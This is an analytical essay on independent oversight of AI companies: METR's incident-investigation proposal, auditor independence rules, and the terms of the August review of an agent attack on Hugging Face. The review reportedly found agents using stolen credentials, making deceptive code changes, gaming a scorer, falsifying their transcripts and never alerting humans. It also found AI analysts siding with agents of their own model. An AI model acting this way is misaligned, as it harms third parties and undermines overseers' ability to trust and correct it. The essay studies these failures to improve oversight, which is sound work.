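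Courts, prosecutors and Congress can demand documents from OpenAI in some circumstances. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and a House subcommittee asked for a briefing. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

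An AI agency might also need the NTSB's power to publish confidential business information. The NTSB can do this when it needs the information to support a key finding, after giving the company at least ten days' notice. With that power, the agency could have decided whether readers needed the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November assessment.

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

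Investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions and with which safeguards running. They would ask whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as particular training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove that cause. METR made clear that its August review with Redwood was much narrower.

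The proposed access is broad. Investigators would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts or rebuild the environments in which the incidents happened
- interview staff
- search the training data automatically, for example to count how often similar incidents had occurred during training

METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. These would be the closest equivalent to testing a part from a crashed plane, because their results could contradict both the company's explanation and the model's own. But they would depend heavily on the developer, which has the data and computers needed to retrain the model.

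The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on companies to volunteer. A developer could agree to an investigation of an embarrassing but minor incident and refuse one that might delay a product.

In such an investigation, as in the party system, a developer's engineers could help reconstruct events and sign the factual notes, then leave before the investigators decide why the agents behaved as they did. The company could publish its own explanation alongside the report. This separation matters even more for AI than for aircraft, because METR's central question, what "motives" drove the agents, depends heavily on judgment.

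A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to give the public basic facts. Those early reports could sensibly follow the practice of the NTSB, which releases only verified facts and leaves the cause open until it adopts its final report. If Anthropic had done the same in July, it could have disclosed its three break-ins just as quickly without offering an explanation that it had to revise in September.

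## Rules on who may audit an AI company

The company under examination usually decides who may take part in an AI audit, whereas the NTSB decides who may take part in a crash investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the outside teams that assess it. The magazine disclosed a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

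Researchers have proposed fairly strict rules, and several American states have passed laws. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture breaks at least one of the proposed rules, and Anthropic says the funding should eventually change.

### Where the rules come from

The loosest current text is the voluntary White House accord, in which executives of six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR quotes it. That phrase sets no limit on who owns the auditor, who pays it or what else it sells to the company, so almost any outside review would qualify. CNBC notes that the accord and the companies' earlier pledges left open how to fund evaluators, how much access to give them and who they should report to. OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessors as fulfilling the accord, and thezvi finds that plausible.

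Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, is also permissive. It describes how member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves a lot to each company's judgment.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies to a particular evaluation rather than to the organisation doing it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its minimum conditions. Evaluators must have enough access, computing power and time, they must control the scope, methods and presentation of their work, and they must be open about their methods. The same evaluator can therefore meet the standard on one evaluation and fail it on another, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

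The researchers' letter of 18 September 2026 sets conditions on the organisation instead. Under its minimum terms, quoted in The Straits Times, a "meaningfully independent" evaluator should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no reward that depends on its findings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was among the first signatories. By early October more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

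*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal. Under it, auditors would examine a company's security, decision-making and internal use of AI as well as its models. They would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between the industry and auditing. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

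The people behind these proposals overlap. Conrad Stosz of Transluce worked on both AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many other authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research. All three organisations now assess OpenAI. People who do this work know which contract terms cause trouble, but they also gain if the rules keep competitors out. Agreement between the two texts is therefore weaker support for a rule than agreement between unconnected authors would be, and readers should look at the reasons for each rule.

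### Ownership and staff shares

The September letter has the strictest rule on ownership because it covers ownership by any frontier AI company, not only the one under examination. How the rule applies depends on what "owned" means. Goodfire, the OpenAI assessor in which Anthropic invested, probably passes if the word means a controlling stake, but if any stake counts, it fails for as long as Anthropic keeps its shares. The letter could resolve this by stating a percentage.

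An evaluator's staff can own shares in an AI company even if the evaluator's own ownership raises no conflict of interest. Anthropic's position is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which is stricter than the letter's minimum terms, since those concern the organisation. But someone who owns shares in a competitor could still evaluate Anthropic and profit from a harsh finding. A ban on owning shares in any frontier AI company would remove both this incentive and the incentive to be lenient.

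Brundage and colleagues' disclosure rule would at least reveal auditors' shareholdings. A ban on holding shares seems better when the auditor can sell them. It is harder to set a rule for former employees, because they may own shares in a company that is not yet public and have few chances to sell.

Neither kind of rule reaches donors, such as the foundation with Anthropic shares that Bass says funds METR.

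### Who pays

The letter's minimum terms allow an AI company to pay its evaluator, as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues do not rule out such fees either, though they want researchers to explore alternatives urgently. METR has a stricter policy of refusing company money.

The most ambitious proposals would end evaluators' financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. A plan in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because donations have been too small and unpredictable to support the field. Kalkar and colleagues look for a way to make evaluators financially independent without making taxpayers pay for them.

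Pooled funding weakens each company's influence over the evaluator. If five companies contribute equally, an angry one can withdraw only a fifth of the money. But all five might prefer gentle assessments, and they could end a voluntary pool whenever they wanted. A compulsory levy would prevent them from ending the funding. Someone other than the companies would also have to choose the evaluators, for the reasons that emerged from Gujarat.

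Government funding can instead expose evaluators to political pressure. A government that wants its AI industry to grow could cut the budget of an evaluator that embarrassed a leading company. Brundage and colleagues ask for auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, which public funding alone would not ensure.

Evaluators can also depend on things other than money. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects that evaluated AI and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models. Across the cases, evaluators who designed the tests without controlling the computers, data and models needed to run them were at most partially independent.

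That result follows partly from the definition, since Adan and colleagues count evaluators as independent only if they can repeat and continue their work without a provider's approval. It still shows that rules covering only fees leave a gap. Adan and colleagues say an evaluator controls a grant while the funding lasts, but only partly controls free credits from a provider, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR's free credits from OpenAI make it partly dependent, whatever its policy on fees.

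### Pay that depends on the result

The September letter rules out "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". This is the easiest rule to defend, because any competent evaluator can comply by refusing contracts with such terms.

An evaluator paid a flat fee still faces most of the pressure to please the company, because a critical report can lose them the next contract. Brundage and colleagues' standard terms of engagement are meant to address this problem, and would work best if they also fixed the length of an auditor's term and limited the company's power to dismiss the auditor.

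Applied literally, the ban could block a useful incentive like Gujarat's accuracy bonus, which depended on the auditors' findings. Better wording would ban rewards that depend on whether the findings favour the company but allow rewards for accuracy.

### Other business and job moves

The letter bars "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, but the word "significant" is the weak point. A threshold based on a consultancy's total revenue would miss the pressure on the partner who runs the contract, a problem accounting firms know well.

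Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for job moves in both directions. Someone leaving OpenAI would wait before auditing AI companies, and an auditor would wait before taking a job at one. The second waiting period would have addressed the case of the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment. Such a rule should cover job talks as well as job offers, since hoping for an offer may influence a person more than having one.

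Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies have been discussing whether to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, so that they can't carry secrets to a competitor. This is reasonable for individual staff. If the limit applied to whole organisations, it would make them less independent, because an organisation with a single client loses all its evaluation work if that client leaves.

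### Beliefs about AI

Rules about money can be clear because people can sell shares or turn down a fee, but people can't put aside a belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are absurd. A ban on strong opinions would also exclude many of the people who chose this work because of their opinions.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that ideological interests, as well as industry, could capture the new evaluation bodies. To reduce that risk, they propose that lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent evaluation, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. Evaluators would apply those criteria but would not choose which risks deserve regulation. They leave the wider problem of ideological conflicts to further research.

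This would stop evaluators from steering attention to the danger they care most about, but it would do little about how they read an ambiguous transcript. Having them write down what they expect to find before they start would help with that, because readers could then see whether the evidence had changed their minds.

### What the law requires

According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. From 2028, its law SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments audited every year by qualified professionals from an independent third party.

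California has focused on the auditors. Under SB 813, an organisation can apply to a state agency to be designated an "independent verification organization", which checks whether AI systems meet set criteria. The applicant has to demonstrate expertise, documented methods and independence. Organisations that want the title need the designation by 2028, but SB 813 does not require any company to hire a designated organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

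Much will therefore depend on how California's agency interprets "independence". Leaving the details to an agency lets it adapt the test as auditors and contracts change, but also gives companies a chance to lobby for a weak one. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic state assembly member who supported the new laws, has pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

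State senator Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 813, has called on countries and on companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees. The companies have knowledge those committees need, but they would also help define who counts as independent of them. It would therefore be wise to let them advise the committees but not vote.

A law also has to specify whom an auditor must be independent from. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry as a whole. That test is demanding enough that an evaluator that takes no fees but relies on free model access from several companies might fail it, even though it would pass a test that covered only financial ties to the company under review.

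The proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require organisations licensed through the US Department of Commerce to assess large developers every six months. Under a separate discussion draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would do most of the licensing. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of these bills acknowledge the lack of standards for judging AI systems or the verifiers, and borrow from existing guidance to fill the gap.

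Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define what that means in practice. A company and its evaluator could both believe they were following the code but disagree about what the evaluator should see.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture on the same date as the researchers' letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, testing safeguards and assessing whether models act as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

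Anthropic and Accenture also do extensive other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude as part of the companies' joint business group. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture sells a security product built on Claude and has projected that its work with AI partners including Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double within a year.

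| Rule | Strict version | How Accenture measures up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Passes |
| Other business | No significant business with any frontier AI company | Fails |
| Payment | Money comes from a pool or a government | Fails, because Anthropic pays directly |
| Pay tied to findings | None | Depends on the contract |
| Staff shares | None in the company evaluated | Depends on the rules for Accenture's team |
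| Job moves | A waiting period in both directions | Depends on the rules for Accenture's team |

Accenture's failure to meet the rule on other business is the most serious, because that conflict would remain even if someone else paid for the evaluation. Its work with OpenAI doesn't offset its ties to Anthropic. Accenture gains when companies adopt AI from any developer, so both relationships give it a reason to avoid alarming findings.

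Part of Anthropic's case for Accenture is that the firm knows from this commercial experience how businesses use AI in practice and will bring that knowledge to the evaluation. The argument is reasonable for dangers that appear when companies deploy AI, such as agents with too much access to a customer's systems. It is less convincing for judging whether a model in training is learning to deceive its developers, because few of Accenture's ordinary clients have any experience relevant to that.

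Anthropic also argues that the work is too important and urgent to wait. It said that "funding should come from pooled or government sources" in the long term, but that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic had already proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

The sums involved support this argument. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, while METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. No evaluator that relies on donations is likely to match Accenture's budget soon. But Anthropic could have given the money to a trust and let the trustees choose the evaluator, without waiting for a government to act or other companies to join.

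In its statement about funding, Anthropic concedes that a better system should exist, but it gives up nothing by saying so until someone builds one. The statement is some evidence that Anthropic understands the conflict of interest, but not that Accenture's findings will be free from it.

Accenture has reasons to be strict. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers, and the $1 billion it plans to invest would be poorly spent if nobody believed its reports. Anthropic can also bring in more evaluators and has discussed an embedded pilot with METR, which METR would fund itself. If METR could recheck a sample of Accenture's work, Accenture would have much more to lose from a lenient finding.

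Without such rechecks, a favourable finding from Accenture would deserve a likelihood ratio closer to Gujarat's 1.5 than to the example auditor's 9, and a critical finding would deserve far more weight.

Accenture's access could still make its work valuable. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current work reaches the lowest level, AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a single system. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

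Employee-level access could move Accenture towards AAL-2, while a strictly independent evaluator with less access might stay at AAL-1. The independent evaluator would be less likely to hide a problem, but its limited access would also make it less likely to find one. A report should therefore state the assurance level and the evaluator's conflicts of interest separately, so that readers don't mistake deep access for independence.

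### Whether strict rules would leave anyone to do the work

The main objection to strict rules is that they would exclude most of the people able to audit an AI company. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models. CNBC describes the existing evaluators as a handful of small groups. People who have never worked for an AI company, accepted credits from one or made friends with its staff may have no experience examining unreleased models.

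The objection is reasonable because a less competent auditor's verdict is weaker evidence. Suppose a strict rule replaces the example auditor, who is right about 90% of systems when honest, with someone who has no conflict but is right about only 75%. The replacement's "safe" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 3. The rule weakens the evidence if the original auditor had a 10% chance of being a rubber stamp, which gives a ratio of 4.8, but strengthens it if the chance was 50%, which gives a ratio of 1.7. The two auditors' "safe" verdicts are equally strong evidence when the chance is about 23%.

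The replacement is worse at finding fault in every case. Its "unsafe" verdict has a ratio of 3, while the original auditor's stays at 9 however strong the suspicion. This suggests using conflicted experts to look for problems and letting people without a conflict decide whether to clear a company. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal for consortia and subcontracting, an independent organisation could lead an audit and write the conclusions, and hire a specialist with industry ties to test one part of the system.

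The objection also applies much more to some rules than to others. A ban on rewards for favourable findings excludes nobody. A ban on other business would exclude Accenture and perhaps other large consultancies, but not most of the specialist nonprofits. A ban on shares mainly affects people who can't sell them.

Cooling-off periods have the biggest downside, because they exclude people who have just left AI companies and know how the current systems work. The field moves so fast that their knowledge may be outdated after a two-year wait. A shorter wait, or one that applied only to audits of their former employer, would keep more of them available. Under the narrower rule, though, a former OpenAI employee who audits Anthropic might still own OpenAI shares or feel loyal to old colleagues. A ban on owning such shares would remove the financial conflict, and disclosure would at least reveal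 the possible loyalty.

The shortage of auditors is partly due to a lack of money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. The Fortune commentary argues that the FRONTIER AI Act would create one, because a legal duty to undergo assessments would give engineers and security researchers a reason to build careers outside the AI companies. But mandatory audits would also increase demand immediately, and a rushed expansion could fill the field with people who can only complete a checklist. Illinois' start date of 2028 leaves some time to train auditors.

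Regulators can also save scarce auditors for the cases that need them. Kalkar and colleagues would not require independent verification of every AI tool. The same model might need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails. They cite a survey in which respondents thought verification organisations were most useful where harm could be severe or hard to reverse.

Relying on the few evaluators that AI companies already trust is also risky. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times. If three or four groups do all the evaluations, a company can't easily replace a compromised one, and a regulator may hesitate to punish it. Companies and regulators have the same difficulty with the largest accounting firms.

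Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities, so that a small team could qualify to audit security without expertise in other areas. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American companies' accountants. Such a body could also handle the shortage of auditors openly, by granting exemptions from a cooling-off period when no one else has the necessary skill. Each exemption would need a published reason and an end date, or exemptions would soon become the norm.

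## How access and publication terms shape what reviewers can report

Even an evaluator with no conflict of interest from ownership, payment or job moves may be able to publish only what the company shows it and agrees to release. The contract sets many of these limits before the work begins, including the period under review, the questions, which staff the evaluator may speak to and what the company can cut. METR and Redwood's August report on the Hugging Face attack is a useful case because the investigators described their terms in detail.

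### The terms of the August investigation

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let three investigators work on its premises for two days. It then invited them back twice, on 5–6 August and 15–16 August. According to METR, the second visit was partly to clarify how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, and the third was to fill gaps the investigators had identified.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It left out three topics from METR's July proposal for such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it.

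OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts support the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date.

The other main terms were:

- **Redaction.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms.
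- **Comments on the draft.** OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.
- **Payment.** The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits.
- **The main model.** About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.
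- **Data and staff.** The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR could have paid for the credits, which came to less than 1% of the funding commitments it had recently raised, but it would have had more trouble replacing the permissions that came with them. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the investigators' AI tools could process from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute to 400 million. It also gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block cybersecurity material. The investigators could not have got through the records in six days without these favours, which only OpenAI could grant.

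The return visits changed the report considerably. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 (including some duplicates), selected with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. A set chosen for signs of an attack will make attacking look more typical than it was. On the third visit, the investigators also learned that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators might have published that mistake, even though they were honest and capable.

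### What the footnote about future access admits

The report's fifth footnote gives two reasons for caution. METR needs good working relationships with AI companies, and it does not want to discourage them from volunteering information about incidents. Both reasons push a writer towards gentler wording, but only the first is a private interest, since the public will learn less about the next incident if the company involved keeps outsiders away.

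The investigators admitted that these concerns had "impacted judgment calls", but they stood by their substantive claims. If those claims are sound, readers can rely on the report's facts more than on its tone, and should be careful about drawing conclusions from what it does not stress.

The praise for OpenAI deserves the least weight. The footnote calls the company "very forthcoming". That may well be true, but a reviewer hoping to be invited back would have written much the same about a less helpful company. The long account of the investigation's limitations is more credible because it makes the work of both METR and OpenAI look less complete.

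The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 exact extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. Outsiders can't tell how much the wording changed. Someone both sides trusted could read both versions and say whether the changes had made the findings milder, without revealing any secrets.

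### AI models as conflicted analysts

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol agents as analysts. They searched transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long and picked out a small number of passages for people to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

Some of the analysts' faults came from ordinary incompetence. One analyst invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood investigator, wrote that the analysts' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

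Others looked more like partiality, as METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. A second opinion from the same model adds very little, because two copies of a model are likely to share the same biases.

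METR worried that the analysts might have made the agents' motives look better, or their coordination more impressive, than they were. The first bias leaves unflattering findings about the agents' honesty largely intact. Agents faked parts of their own records, and an analyst inclined to defend them would have had no reason to invent that. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says the review found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to unwanted behaviour, and none did so. A sympathetic analyst would have been more likely to overstate that number than understate it.

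The same bias seriously weakens a more comforting finding. In a summary of the investigation for Redwood Research, Greenblatt wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Sympathetic analysts might have reported this whether or not it was true. The summary's example of the most serious cases is a malicious code change with a misleading description, apparently the same change an analyst had failed to describe plainly.

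The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 of about 1,300 contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, so they probably did not distort the account of the attack. But the automated search missed several that the investigators already knew about. If it caught only half, the true share would be closer to 15% than 7%. Some of these agents could write to their own transcripts, and records of an agent's actions are good evidence against its own account only when the agent can't write to them.

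Despite these problems, using AI was probably the right choice. Three people could not have read the material in the time they had, and METR says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible. But a different model could have reread a random sample of the transcripts. OpenAI would understandably hesitate to send its agents' reasoning to a competitor's servers, but an openly downloadable model can run on OpenAI's own computers. Even if such a model made more mistakes, it would be less likely to make the same ones, and there would be no risk of it favoring copies of itself.

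### Which findings deserve the most weight

OpenAI had the right to cut non-public information from the report, but it let through findings that were damaging to it. The report says that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated with each other, that about 700 joined the attack, and that agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. OpenAI could not have hidden the attack itself, because Hugging Face had its own records of the break-in, but only OpenAI's files showed how many agents had cooperated and what they were thinking. These findings therefore deserve nearly as much weight as they would from a reviewer with no ties to OpenAI.

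The chronology may be more embarrassing for OpenAI than the number of agents. After agents gained administrator rights over an internal system in June, their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July and a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some tests, replaced the system with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began running the same day. These facts are damaging, but leaving them in was a smaller concession than it looks, because OpenAI had already described the earlier problem in a public talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and had little to gain by removing this part in late August.

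The finding about the agents' motives is less secure than the counts, because the investigators had no time to check the AI-assigned labels behind it carefully. Platformer, whose columnist discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, credits the report with correcting the belief that the agents wanted the test's answers. AI analysts labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one label, and 97 showed interest in the scorer while 89 showed interest in task solutions or other agents' work. When the analysts had to pick a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they would have gained little by stealing them.

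The answer to the question OpenAI added helps the company. The test's designers estimate that between 30% and 40% of its targets were impossible to break in the intended way, and METR explains that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Readers needn't trust OpenAI for that figure, since other people designed the test. But the agreement let the investigators examine how the test had contributed to the attack and not how OpenAI's training had, so someone who read only the answer could easily blame the test too much.

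**A statement that the investigators did not see something** is only as strong as the chance that they would have seen it. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. However, most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly because of technical resets, and some appeared to stop early. As a partial check, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI could not have withheld the transcripts of many agents that wrote these messages without failing the check, unless it had also removed their messages.

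No comparable check supports the statement that nobody noticed GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, and the investigators were not confident that they would have caught a lie. The evidence that agents had not tampered with the message board is stronger but incomplete. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained much wider access to its systems. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

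If METR's report leaves out a question because it was out of scope, the omission is not evidence about the answer, because the investigators would have left it out whatever the answer was. For example, OpenAI's own report says that agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence is consistent with agents having left copies of themselves running inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had. The period METR's report covers ends on 13 July, so the report is not evidence for or against his view.

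California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. The state sued in November, and its attorney general said that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As a party to the lawsuit, California has an incentive to count generously, but a court can order OpenAI to produce records that an invited reviewer could only ask for.

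METR's report does not confirm OpenAI's either. OpenAI based its report partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work. Readers who saw two consistent reports on the same day could easily have thought that one endorsed the other.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Many critics objected to calling the report independent. OpenAI had decided whom to invite, set the dates and kept the power to cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same people, or anyone, after the next incident. Three investigators with six days and no access to the main model could not run the experiments that might have shown why it behaved as it did. Some critics praised the investigators but faulted OpenAI, which could now claim credit for outside scrutiny without giving up control of it. They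 wanted something closer to an air-crash inquiry, with legal powers.

The investigators called the arrangement an "excellent precedent", and they had some good reasons. No law required OpenAI to let them in, and it did so while its own inquiry was still going on, when outsiders could most easily have found something embarrassing. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and it supplied more data when they complained of gaps. The investigators also had an interest in praising OpenAI, because companies are more likely to repeat an exercise that brings them praise. But readers can check most of their reasons for the praise in the report, without relying on their opinion.

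Part of the disagreement is about the word "independent". The investigators chose their methods and reached their own conclusions, but they did not choose the subject or have final say over the text. It is therefore fair to call their analysis independent, but not the whole investigation.

The critics are right that calling this evaluation a precedent is dangerous. If the next company copies the six days and the seven questions, it can say it met the standard METR praised. The terms of later evaluations are therefore a better test of the investigators' optimism than anything in the August report.

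### What a redaction statement is worth

The August report states on its first page that, except where it notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says nearly the same about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report discussed redactions in more depth. It found that Anthropic's redactions to its own report were, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic gave, and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

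A redaction statement makes it harder for a company to cut material without readers knowing. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. If they failed to agree on an important one, METR could still use the statement on the first page to warn readers that something was missing. The possibility of that warning makes important cuts less attractive to OpenAI.

The statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions on seven questions. According to the report, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. That context may have mattered little to those conclusions, but it could matter a great deal to a reader who wants to know why the model behaved this way. The statement also doesn't cover changes to emphasis and tone, which is where the investigators felt the pressure, judging by the footnote.

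OpenAI imposed stricter publication terms on the pilot review of its monitoring system, which METR and Redwood carried out over much of the same period. CNA reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. They could not disclose those redactions, so readers can't infer from the absence of a redaction notice how much, if anything, OpenAI cut. METR and Redwood did tell readers about the restriction, and said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

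By contrast, when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, METR could disclose the redactions, so readers at least knew they couldn't check the conclusions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In mid-October, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a person familiar with them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October.

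Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them in public. Evaluators in the third tier also get access close to an employee's.

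METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted information.

These terms are a clear improvement on the August ones, which let OpenAI cut anything non-public. Anthropic can cut only material that fits a defined category. The right to dispute a redaction also gives METR leverage, because Anthropic would have to defend the cut to readers who could not see the missing material but knew that METR thought the cut was unjustified.

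Anthropic still keeps customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (how a model is built internally) off limits. The architecture exclusion could matter for safety because some researchers worry that new architectures could make models' reasoning much harder for people to monitor. METR might see monitoring get worse at Anthropic but be unable to examine or publish the cause. Anthropic has a real reason for the restriction, since a leaked design could be very valuable to a competitor. It would help if METR could at least state whether the restriction had limited a particular conclusion.

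The new terms also did not cover all of METR's reviews at once. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of another section of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic held a veto over that review. METR may have done that work under an earlier agreement. Readers should look for the terms of each review rather than assume that METR always works for Anthropic under the best ones.

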